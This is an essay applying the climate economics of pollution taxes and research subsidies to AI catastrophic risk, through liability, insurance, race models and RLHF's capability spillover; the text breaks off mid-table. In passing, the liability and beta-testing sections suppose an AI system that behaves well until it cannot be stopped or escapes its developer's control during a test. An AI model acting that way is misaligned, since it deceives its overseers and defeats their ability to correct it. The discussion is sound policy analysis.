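# Where the two-market-failure model of climate economics breaks down for AI risk

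## The climate model and the conditions it depends on

Climate economists use the two-market-failure model to explain why private firms develop too little clean technology. Polluters do not pay for the damage their emissions do, so they have little reason to buy cleaner equipment. Inventors have little reason to develop that equipment because they collect only part of what their inventions are worth. Economists treat these as separate failures and recommend that governments correct the first by putting a price on the damage and the second by supporting research.

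People who want to lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. A foundation or a ministry can pay for AI safety research, meaning technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. It can also pay for governance effort, meaning the money and labour that go into rules, audits, agreements and the institutions that enforce them. The climate model seems to offer a ready-made way to divide the budget, with governance in place of the carbon price and safety research in place of clean technology. Whether the model applies to AI depends on a few conditions that climate economists seldom have to state, because greenhouse gases meet most of them fairly well.

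### Two failures, two remedies

The usual reference for the model is *A tale of two market failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2005). It starts with the externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who have no say in it and that the actor does not count. In the paper's example, a factory owner uses labour and steel sparingly because both cost money, but has no such reason to limit smoke. One remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. A legal limit on emissions, with permits that firms can trade, also puts a price on each tonne.

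Knowledge creates a positive externality, unlike pollution. A new idea is close to a public good, which everyone can use and which one person's use does not diminish. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) give the example of a better mousetrap in *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment*. Once it is on sale, competitors can learn from it, and competition forces the inventor to sell it for less than it is worth to buyers. When others use a discovery without paying the discoverer, the benefit they get is called a knowledge spillover. Patents limit the inventor's loss but do not end it. Markets therefore produce too much pollution and too little knowledge. Jaffe and colleagues call clean technology "doubly underprovided" because it suffers from both failures.

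An invented example shows how the failures combine. A factory will emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant over its remaining life, and each tonne does 40 dollars of harm to the neighbours. An inventor could develop a cleaner process in two steps, each removing 50 tonnes. Running the process costs the factory 10 dollars per tonne removed. The first step costs 600 dollars to develop and the second costs 1,200. Each step would spare the neighbours 2,000 dollars of harm for 500 dollars of running costs, a gain of 1,500 dollars before research costs, so both are worth developing. But the inventor captures only half of what the process saves the factory.

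With no policy, the factory would lose 10 dollars a tonne by going clean, so the inventor has no customer and stays out of the market.

If the government now taxes each tonne at 40 dollars, going clean saves the factory 30 dollars a tonne, or 1,500 dollars per step, of which the inventor gets 750. That covers the first step but not the second, which costs 1,200. If the government instead pays half the research bill and leaves pollution untaxed, the inventor still has no customer. Even paying the whole bill would not help, since the factory would not use the finished process and the public would be 1,800 dollars poorer. The second step is profitable only with both the tax and the half-subsidy, because it then costs the inventor 600 dollars and brings in 750.

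| Policy | Inventor's income per step | Steps developed | Tonnes emitted | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 100 | 0 |
| Half of research costs paid, no tax | 0 | none | 100 | 0 |
| Tax of 40 per tonne, no research support | 750 | first only | 50 | 900 |
| Tax and research support | 750 | both | 0 | 1,200 |

In this table, the tax alone achieves three quarters of the possible gain, while the subsidy alone achieves nothing. Climate economists also consider the tax more important. Jaffe and colleagues expect a price on emissions to be the most important single element of a cost-effective policy. Their reason fits the example, since an inventor who keeps only a share of the return still responds more when the return is larger. Stavins made the same case to a general audience in the environmental magazine Grist in 2010, writing that two market failures need two instruments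 and that carbon pricing and research support are complements, each necessary and neither sufficient.

Jaffe and colleagues make an exception where lawmakers refuse to set a carbon price. They accept research support as one of the few options left, justified as long as its benefits exceed its costs, though a costly substitute for the price. They add that a government can pay for research today but can hardly bind its successors to a carbon price decades ahead. A donor is in a similar position, since he cannot levy a tax and can at most pay people to design one and argue for it.

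Trained scientists are scarce in the short run, so part of any sudden increase in research funding goes to higher salaries instead of additional research, unless somebody also pays to train more scientists. Returns are also uneven across programmes. Jaffe and colleagues cite a US National Research Council review of two decades of federal energy programmes, which found only a handful of highly valuable ones. The Council estimated that those few paid for the whole portfolio.

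### Where the researchers go

So far the model explains why there is too little clean research. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, explain why the shortage can feed on itself. In their model an economy makes its output from two inputs, one clean and one dirty, and each scientist chooses which of the two sectors to work in. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so the reward depends on how good the machines in that sector already are. The expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

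Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

where the subscripts c and d stand for the clean and dirty sectors, η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p the price of the sector's input, L the labour employed there, A the average quality of its machines at the outset, and α the weight of machines in production. The price term draws scientists towards the backward sector, whose product is scarce and therefore dear. The last two terms draw them towards the sector that is already large and advanced. If the two inputs can replace each other readily enough, size and head start outweigh price.

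In the model, dirty technology (fossil fuels) starts out more advanced than clean technology. Without any policy, every scientist therefore works on dirty technology, which widens the gap and makes dirty research still more attractive. Dirty production grows without limit, so the environment eventually passes a point from which it cannot recover, which Acemoglu and colleagues define as an environmental disaster.

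Their best policy again has two parts. A tax on the dirty input deals with present damage, and a subsidy for clean research changes what scientists work on. (A further subsidy corrects the monopoly pricing of machines, which is unrelated to the climate.) A tax alone could do both jobs, but it would typically have to be higher than the damage warrants. In the factory example, the tax would have to rise from 40 to 58 dollars a tonne to make the second step profitable without research support. Any other polluter facing that rate would spend up to 58 dollars to prevent 40 dollars of harm.

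The 2012 paper was influential because it argued that the research subsidy can be temporary if clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology. Once clean technology has pulled ahead, profit-seeking scientists stay in the clean sector without the subsidy. The same incentive makes delay costly, because each year of waiting adds to the lead that clean technology must make up.

It is well established that inventors respond to prices. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of air conditioners, which became cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices jumped. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a later review by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, reports ample further evidence. The evidence is weaker for the runaway towards disaster and for the claim that support can be temporary. Both are results of a simplified two-sector model,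 and they hold only for some values of its parameters.

### What the advice takes for granted

Behind the recommendation to tax the harm and subsidise the research stand at least six conditions.

1. Somebody can measure the harm and put a price on it. In the factory example the figure of 40 dollars did most of the work: at a tax of 10 dollars or less, nobody would pay for the cleaner process. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, make the same demand of any tax on AI. Electricity and water pass the test because utilities already meter them.

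2. Clean research does little to strengthen the dirty sector. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that progress in one sector does not directly improve the other, and they defend this by observing that better fossil-fuel technology does not translate into better renewable energy. They allow that some leakage would leave their results standing, if it is limited. But if every advance in solar panels also made coal cheaper to burn, a subsidy for solar research would buy pollution along with the panels.

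3. A clean substitute exists, or research can produce one. Electricity from a wind turbine runs the same refrigerator as electricity from coal. The AI counterpart would be a system that is equally useful and reliably pursues its developers' intentions, so that alignment (the research aimed at producing such systems) becomes the clean energy of AI.

4. Emitters are many and small. Grist readers learned from Stavins that only a price can shift the "millions of decentralized decisions" an economy makes every day, and that a price also gets the cuts made where they are cheapest, because the cost of cutting varies so much between sources. Both arguments lose force when a regulator could fit all the emitters around one table.

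5. The regulator can observe emissions. A tax on something the taxpayer can hide is largely a tax on honesty. The information problems that Jaffe and colleagues discuss lie elsewhere, between inventors and the investors who cannot judge their projects, or between landlords who choose the insulation and tenants who pay the heating bill.

6. Rank among rivals plays no part. A factory that fits a filter bears the cost of the filter, but it does not forfeit a prize to the factory across the river. Jaffe and colleagues do mention rivalry, in a footnote. One firm's research can eat into the profits that other firms expect from theirs, an effect economists call rent-stealing, and in theory this could lead to too much research. They set the possibility aside because the evidence suggests that knowledge spillovers are the stronger force. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence on research and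 development in general, which says little about a contest in which coming first might be worth more than everything else combined.

If the first or fifth condition fails, the case for the tax is weaker, but the case for research is intact or perhaps stronger. If the second fails, the case for the research subsidy is weaker. If the sixth fails, both remedies may be aimed at the wrong problem, since firms would then have a reason to hurry that neither was designed to offset.

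### The analogy in use

Policy researchers already reason about AI in these terms. The most developed case is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in March 2025. The report draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health, and its tables compare climate stability and AI safety under the same headings. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues diagnose the problem as climate economists do. A company that invests in safety pays the whole cost but cannot capture the whole benefit, so markets may supply too little safety, and each company or country is tempted to rely on others' precautions.

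The report acknowledges two problems with the comparison. One, which it calls the "safety-capability paradox", is that developing safety measures often requires advanced capabilities and may produce more of them. This bears directly on the second condition. The other is that a few companies and states do most of the advanced development, and calling safety everybody's responsibility could let those few avoid theirs. The report recommends no particular policy, and not all of its sixteen authors endorse every point.

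Blomquist and colleagues draw a distinction that deserves more attention from people dividing budgets. They separate goods that need everyone's combined effort, goods that are only as strong as the weakest contributor, and goods that a single breakthrough can supply to everyone. They find elements of each in AI safety. Cutting emissions depends mostly on combined effort, since a tonne avoided has the same value in any country. Governance has the stronger claim to funding if AI safety depends chiefly on the most careless developer, because someone has to change that developer's behaviour, while research does if safety depends on one technical discovery that everyone would gladly adopt.

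Other authors have applied the remedies from climate economics to AI. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, along with higher electricity bills and lost jobs, and present taxes as a complement to other rules. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of computing operations a company uses, but to address wasted energy, not catastrophe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares audits and fines with subsidies in a model of the firms that build and buy AI systems. In the model, both approaches raise investment in safety. Fines need no extra funds from the regulator, but they cut profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise profits but need funding.

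### Counting risk without tonnes

Climate policy has a natural unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. A catastrophe that can happen only once needs a different one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses hazard: the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard, H. Probabilities do not add up in this way, because a catastrophe in the second month requires that the first month passed safely. The chance of getting through the whole period is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is

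P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent, slightly less than the 12 percent given by simple addition. The difference is large at higher levels. With H = 1.386, e^(−H) is 0.25 and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as the upper end of a range for a period of very fast AI development. He also runs his model at 25 percent. Neither number is an estimate of the actual risk.

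The conversion matters for a budget because the effect of a given cut in hazard depends on the starting probability. A programme that lowers cumulative hazard by 0.1 would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 72.4 percent. If the probability started at 25 percent, where H is about 0.288, the same programme would reduce it to 17.1 percent, a drop three times as large.

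## Can the harm be priced?

The tax in the factory example worked because inspectors could count the tonnes, economists knew that each one did 40 dollars of harm, and the factory had the money to pay. A Pigouvian tax on AI catastrophe would also need a measurable activity, an estimate of the expected harm from each additional unit of it, and a payer with enough money to cover the tax.

### An activity to measure

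No instrument measures danger directly, so the tax would have to fall on a proxy for it. According to Faivre and Cen, officials must be able to verify the proxy from records, it should track the harm closely, and the taxpayer must be able to reduce it. They compare several candidates with the water and electricity use of data centres in mind, but much of what they find also applies to catastrophe.

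A government could tax AI by the token, the fragment of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models. This tax would fall on the use of finished models but miss most of the training of new ones. A tax on purchases of computing time would cover training as well, but a large developer could escape it by running its own data centres, unless the government also taxed computing that a firm does for itself. A tax on electricity could use existing meters, but a data centre may also serve banks and film studios, and it is hard to separate the electricity used for AI from the rest.

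These taxes are also poorly suited to catastrophic risk because they depend on the amount of computing, whatever its purpose, just as a fuel tax costs sober and drunk drivers the same per mile. A developer that spends a fifth of its computing on safety tests pays tax on the tests too. Faivre and Cen mention credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks, but someone would then have to judge how safe each system is, and much of the appeal of a tax was that it avoided that judgment.

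The harm also changes as the technology develops. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, contrast AI with a factory that pollutes a river, where a government can simply tax the pollution. They point out that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, never mentions large language models in over 100 pages. Legislators deciding what to tax that year might have made a similar omission.

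A tax on computing could still pay for a good deal of oversight, even if it is useless as a price on catastrophe. Faivre and Cen count raising money for oversight among the main reasons to tax AI. They report that the US Congress gave the federal standards institute at least 55 million dollars for AI research in 2026, with up to 10 million for the centre that works on AI standards.

### An estimate of the harm

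Even if everyone agreed that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, a regulator setting the tax would not know how much one more training run adds to that chance. Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn of AI's dangers, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown.

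Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in a 2009 paper on climate catastrophe that the problem can go beyond disagreement, because the expected harm from some risks may have no usable value. Whether it does depends on how fast the chance of a loss shrinks as the loss grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss of 1 trillion dollars has a chance of 1 in 100, and that each loss ten times larger is a tenth as likely. Each size of loss then adds 10 billion dollars to the expected loss, so the total is 30 billion after three sizes, 100 billion after ten, and grows without limit. Probabilities that shrink this slowly are called a fat tail. If each tenfold larger loss were only a hundredth as likely, the sizes would add 10 billion, then 1 billion, then 100 million, and so on, and the total would level off just above 11 billion.

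Weitzman gave two reasons to expect the first pattern. First, scientists have little data on extreme warming, so they can't be sure how wide their range of uncertainty should be, which fattens the tail of the probability distribution. Second, a lost dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, and in the formula economists commonly use, that hurt grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. An analyst can keep the total finite by imposing a limit, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

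The main reply, from William Nordhaus and others, is that the result depends on this last assumption. If ruin counts as infinitely bad, society should give up almost everything to remove even the tiniest chance of it, and nobody behaves that way. If there is a limit to how bad ruin can be, the expected harm is finite again.

The reply is mathematically sound, and it suits AI, where extinction is the worst possible outcome. But a tax office cannot use it to set a rate. A regulator who values the loss at about one year of world output would put it at roughly $100 trillion. Another, who counts 8 billion lives at $10 million each, would put it at $80,000 trillion, before including anyone not yet born, and would set a tax 800 times as high for the same probability.

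### A payer who can pay

Even if the harm could be estimated, a law that made an AI firm pay for the damage it causes could not take more than the firm owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion creates a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 trillion a year, but the firm expects to pay only 1 percent of its $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year, which is 1 percent of the expected harm.

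Steven Shavell analysed this situation in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Someone whose assets fall short of the damage he might do has too little reason to be careful, and too much reason to engage in the risky activity at all. In the example, the distortion is worse for some precautions than for others:

| Precaution | Yearly value to society | Yearly value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance from 1 to 0.5 percent | 500 billion dollars | 5 billion dollars |
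| Cut the loss from 100 to 50 trillion dollars | 500 billion dollars | nothing |

The firm gains nothing from the second precaution because it goes bankrupt either way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wrote in the magazine Noema that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, additional harm is irrelevant to its finances.

A tax paid in advance avoids the problem only if the firm can afford it. Here the correct tax would be 1 trillion dollars a year, which would take the firm's entire value in the first year and so amount to a ban. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be 1 billion dollars a year and the firm could pay the tax. Damages paid after the event would still cover only 10 million dollars of that expected harm.

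### Collecting before the catastrophe

Several authors have looked for ways to make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe leaves nobody to collect. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm lies in cases where compensation is impossible. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages (payments beyond the victims' losses) when an AI system causes the kind of smaller harm that points to a larger danger. He would also hold developers strictly liable, so that victims need not prove negligence. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, identifies the negligence requirement and the limits on punitive damages as the two main gaps in current US law.

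Punitive damages for near misses could work for the invented firm at the lower risk, where the expected catastrophic harm is 1 billion dollars a year. If the flaw behind that risk also causes a near miss about once in ten years, damages of 10 billion dollars per near miss would charge the firm the right amount on average, and it could pay. At a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, the damages would have to be 10 trillion dollars per near miss, ten times what the firm is worth.

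Liability also works only if near misses happen. Weil accepts that it can deter a large accident only when smaller, more likely accidents of a similar kind exist. If an AI system behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, courts would have no earlier harm to punish. On the Institute for Law & AI's blog, he also argues that if one laboratory's conduct prompts the leading laboratories to move faster and take less care, courts could not reasonably hold the first laboratory responsible for the harm the race causes. Another worry, raised in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, was that firms might learn to prevent near misses without reducing the underlying danger. The answer given there was to make damages depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the larger risk, which would be hard for a jury to judge.

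*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that the plan's damages would be unprecedented and might violate the due process clause of the US Constitution. It adds that smaller harms that reliably indicate the larger risk may be hard to find, and that the resulting signal would be too noisy to guide developers. The paper proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk, so that they know what to fix to lower their bill. But this proposal depends on pricing the risk accurately, which requires the same missing estimate.

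Private insurance is another possible way to price the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether it can reduce harm even though people tend to be less careful when someone else covers their losses. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its customers, charging safer ones lower premiums, making customers bear part of each loss and refusing to cover the reckless. It can also pay for safety research. Insurers have sometimes done these things, but they have also sometimes underpriced risks to win business or rewarded customers for superficial compliance. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders, because customers already punish firms for smaller faults in their products.

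Trout, who works at an AI underwriting company, recommends a law requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The law would bar them from using pure captives, insurers that a single company sets up to cover itself. If a firm worth 10 billion dollars had to carry 100 billion of insurance, the policy would cover ten times as much harm as the firm could pay for itself, and the firm would pay premiums every year instead of paying only after a disaster. Harm beyond the policy's limit would remain unpriced. For now, though, major insurers are trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, according to Guerreiro and colleagues.

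### When developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can fail even when the developer can pay it. In their model, one developer has an AI product that might harm bystanders. In the first of two periods, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test by selling only to a limited group. After seeing the results, it decides whether to sell to everyone or withdraw the product. The harm grows with the number of users, and the developer expects less harm than the regulator does.

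If the regulator and the developer held the same beliefs about the risk, it would be enough to charge the developer for all of the harm after it occurred. The developer would expect the same costs as society and would make the right decisions. This rule fails when their beliefs differ. Suppose an accident would cost 100 billion dollars, which the developer can afford. The regulator puts the chance of an accident at 1 percent and expects harm of 1 billion dollars. The developer puts it at 0.01 percent and expects to pay 10 million, so it would refuse to spend 50 million to prevent the accident.

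The government could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate. In the second period the correct tax, after a test that produced information, is

T = N × E_s × μ + χ × (E_s − E_d) × μ

where N is the number of households, μ the number of users, and E_s and E_d the harm per user that society and the developer expect each household to suffer. The developer's own exposure, χ, is 1 if it suffers as much as one household and 0 if it suffers nothing. The first term covers the harm to households. The second corrects for the developer's underestimate of the harm to itself. The first-period tax needs another correction, because an optimist expects the test to end well and so tests on too many people. To set these taxes, the government must know what the developer believes. If it asks, developers have a reason to feign pessimism, since pessimists pay less.

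Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the size of the test and then approve or forbid general release. This is a limit on quantity, as is a risk ceiling, which legally limits the hazard a developer may create per month. An ordinary tax falls short only in setting the size of the test. In the second period, after the test, it works whatever the developer believes, because the government charges nothing if the product is beneficial and takes all the revenue if it is harmful. Even for the test, a tax that jumped to confiscate the revenue of any firm departing from the right size would work as well as regulation, but it would effectively be a prohibition.

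In the paper's model, if taxes are capped at the developer's sales revenue to represent limited liability, charging after the event fails in both periods, even when everyone holds the same beliefs. The two-stage regulation still works under this cap.

The model's treatment of beta testing is weak for catastrophic harms, because it assumes that a test on a thousand people does a thousandth of the harm of a release to a million. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but wrong for a system that helps a single user build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control during the test. If a release cannot be undone, the best policy in the model is to permit it or forbid it outright.

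### Developers would die too

Some people argue that catastrophe is not an externality, because extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else. On this view, a rational and well-informed developer has every reason to avoid it. If developers are still reckless, the cause must be ignorance, and the remedy is to learn more about what AI will do.

Developers bear only a tiny share of the risk. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer who suffers as much as one household counts one share of the harm, while society counts N + 1, where N is the number of households. With 8 billion people in place of the households, the developer's share is about one part in 8 billion. People value their own lives highly, so suppose a founder values his at $100 billion, and a launch would add $5 billion to his fortune and one percentage point to the chance of extinction. The risk costs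 him $1 billion, so he goes ahead. At the lower of the two valuations given earlier, it costs everybody else about $1 trillion.

Ignorance matters, but it is partly a result of the externality. In the model, a developer that bears none of the harm never runs a beta test, because it sells to everyone as soon as customers will pay. A developer that bears some of the harm tests only when the harm it expects to bear exceeds what it can charge. Real developers do test, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Paying for research would still help a developer that wants to be careful but doesn't know how.

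Competition weakens the objection further. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work people do. AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and otherwise both rivals suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

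Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player deploys first if leading pays more than following. The loss D appears in both lines and drops out of the comparison, so the decision does not depend on how terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan uses the name "suicide region" for the values of AGI at which a player deploys to beat the rival although it expects to lose by doing so. With invented figures of π = 0.8 and I = 1 trillion dollars, the lowest values of AGI that justify deployment are:

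| Reason to deploy | If D is 10 trillion | If D is 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| To beat the rival | 1.25 trillion | 1.25 trillion |
| The player expects to gain, counting its own loss | 3.75 trillion | 6.25 trillion |
| Both players together expect to gain | 6.25 trillion | 11.25 trillion |

In the first column of figures, the suicide region runs from 1.25 to 3.75 trillion, and it widens when the loss doubles. Even a player that fully counted its own loss would deploy too early, because it would ignore the other player's loss. Caring about the harm to others does not necessarily help, because a developer gains from deploying first if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. In Tan's model, that gain increases with D.

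Tan's result holds only if waiting would save nobody, because the rival would deploy anyway and no more safely. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice between cooperating and racing. They find that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of coming first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race, while his begins with the race under way. If both are right, fear of a shared catastrophe may keep rivals from starting a race but will not stop a race that has already begun.

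Tan's remedy is a financial liability that falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel out. Deployment happens at the socially best point when the liability equals 2D, the combined loss of both players. The liability would have to be larger if people outside the race were also harmed. Before deploying, the leader would post the money, 20 trillion dollars in the example, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule for severe but survivable accidents. Tan adds that smaller deposits also help, but in the example a deposit of 1 trillion dollars would raise the value at which a player deploys only from 1.25 trillion to 1.5 trillion, while the socially best value is 6.25 trillion.

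Tan is also unclear about when the leader loses the deposit. In his equations, the leader loses it if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in his text, the leader loses it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Only the second version could work for extinction, and it makes the deposit a fine for skipping inspection, so its usefulness depends on the inspectors.

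*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model but makes participation voluntary. The scheme would draw money from the surplus the race generates and use it to speed up safety research. A developer who expects to win the race would still need a reason to join.

### Where a price works

Prices may still work for AI's smaller harms. Faivre and Cen describe a rule in Ohio that makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule limits how much of the cost utilities can pass on to households when capacity goes unused. A price is practical here because electricity is metered and the firms can afford to pay. Damages can also work for many accidents. Guerreiro and colleagues expect charges after the event to work well when developers know more about the risk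 than regulators do, the two broadly agree about it, and courts can enforce payment.

| Harm | Can anyone measure the activity? | Is there a usable estimate? | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain on electricity and water supplies | yes | roughly | yes |
| Accidents that cost less than the firm is worth | after the event | sometimes | yes |
| Disasters that cost more than the firm is worth | partly | disputed | only in part |
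| Extinction | only through stand-ins | no agreed figure | no |

Putting a price on the harms in the first three rows reduces the risk in the fourth only to the extent that the same precautions reduce both. A developer that secures its systems against theft to avoid lawsuits also makes it harder for a terrorist to obtain them. But a developer that trains a chatbot to stop giving bad medical advice has probably done little to prevent loss of control.

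## Does safety research spill over in the right direction?

A donor who concludes that nobody can price an AI catastrophe might spend everything on safety research, much as climate economists turn to supporting research where there is no carbon price. In the factory example, research support without a tax only wasted money. AI safety research could do harm as well, because some of its results also help developers build more powerful systems.

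### Two kinds of spillover

Knowledge spillovers work for AI safety much as they do for clean technology. Suppose three developers each create a third of the hazard, and one of them could find a training method that would lower cumulative hazard by 0.02 if all three used it. Less than 0.007 of that reduction would come from the discoverer's own systems. The discoverer may therefore decide that finding the method is not worth the cost, even though it would be worth it to the world, which is the usual argument for a subsidy.

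Safety research can also have a capability spillover, meaning that its results make AI systems more powerful or bring stronger ones sooner. Economists normally count a useful by-product as a further benefit, but this one could do more harm than the safety result does good if the last stretch of AI development is dangerous and safety researchers need time to prepare for it.

To compare the two effects, a donor needs to know how much risk a lost month adds. Gan calls the relevant quantity the value of a month: the cut in cumulative hazard obtained by reaching the end of a development period one month later. Bringing the end forward by a month adds the same amount. If a project directly removes an amount *a* from cumulative hazard and brings the end forward by *m* months, each of which adds *V*, cumulative hazard changes by

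ΔH = V × m − a

The project lowers the risk only if a is greater than V × m, so it breaks even at m = a / V.

If the direct cut is 0.02 and each month saved adds 0.08 (both figures are invented), a project breaks even when it saves developers a quarter of a month, or about a week. A project that saved them half a month would remove 0.02 and add 0.04, raising a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to about 75.5 percent.

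The 0.08 figure is close to the 0.083 that Gan's model gives for developers racing at full speed. These developers take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A month matters this much because safety researchers keep learning. In the model, a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Waiting also adds risk, because people live with dangerous systems for longer. If safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime, V would be negative in Gan's calibration, and a project that sped up development would lower the risk.

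V also depends on speed. At the much slower pace that Gan's developers would choose if they decided together, a month is worth only 0.0025, and the same project could save them several months before it did any harm. Governance that slows development therefore makes safety research safer to fund. Gan fitted his model to a scenario, so 0.083 is no better established than the 75 percent it is based on. The condition also leaves out how developers react, for instance by racing faster once they feel safer.

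### How a safety method became a product

The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, describes its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015. He was mainly interested in a harder problem, how to supervise AI systems whose actions people cannot easily judge, but most researchers he talked to thought that even training on expensive human ratings was impractical. He set out to show that it could be done, and the first project succeeded in 2017. A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough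 to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which built the necessary infrastructure and finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some of his colleagues began putting it into OpenAI's products. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, in late 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

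Critics see this as a safety project that removed an obstacle to selling AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument in the comments on Christiano's post. He regarded RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and many of the same people worked there.

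Christiano replied that RLHF had mattered little to ChatGPT's success, which he attributed to a convenient chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were. He thought that training a model to imitate well-written dialogues would have worked nearly as well. He also argued that researchers need to implement the basic solution before they can make progress on the harder problems, and that safety researchers don't account for much of total AI progress because there are too few of them and they focus too little on speed.

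Habryka and Christiano gave fairly close estimates of the size of the effect. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at 200 to 500 billion dollars, so an extra 10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano accepted this estimate. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Cancelling the release of ChatGPT might have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought AGI forward by a few days. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly toward building AGI.

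At 0.08 per month, losing four days would add about 0.01 to cumulative hazard, and losing four weeks about 0.07. Those estimates are probably too high, because the time was lost years before the period for which Gan calculates the value of a month. Christiano similarly argues that in 2018 few people were doing anything in a given week to reduce the risk, so losing a week mattered little. But a week lost early also leaves less time for drafting laws and negotiating treaties, which take years.

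An experiment could in principle settle their main disagreement, which was whether imitation would have worked as well as RLHF, but the commenters had only rough comparisons. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released one model without RLHF and a successor with it. Christiano called the difference between them modest, while another user found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than the older model. But OpenAI might also have changed the training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and which he thought behaved too badly to sell, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about its training.

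Another defence of RLHF, that somebody would have developed it anyway, is weaker than it seems. If Christiano's team only brought the method forward by a year, the safety benefit and the boost to capability both came a year early. This shrinks both sides of the break-even condition but may hardly change the ratio between them.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Few people have tried to replace such guesses with data. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied the related question of how far scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, simply reflect general ability.

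They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and served as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means identical rankings, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

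| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
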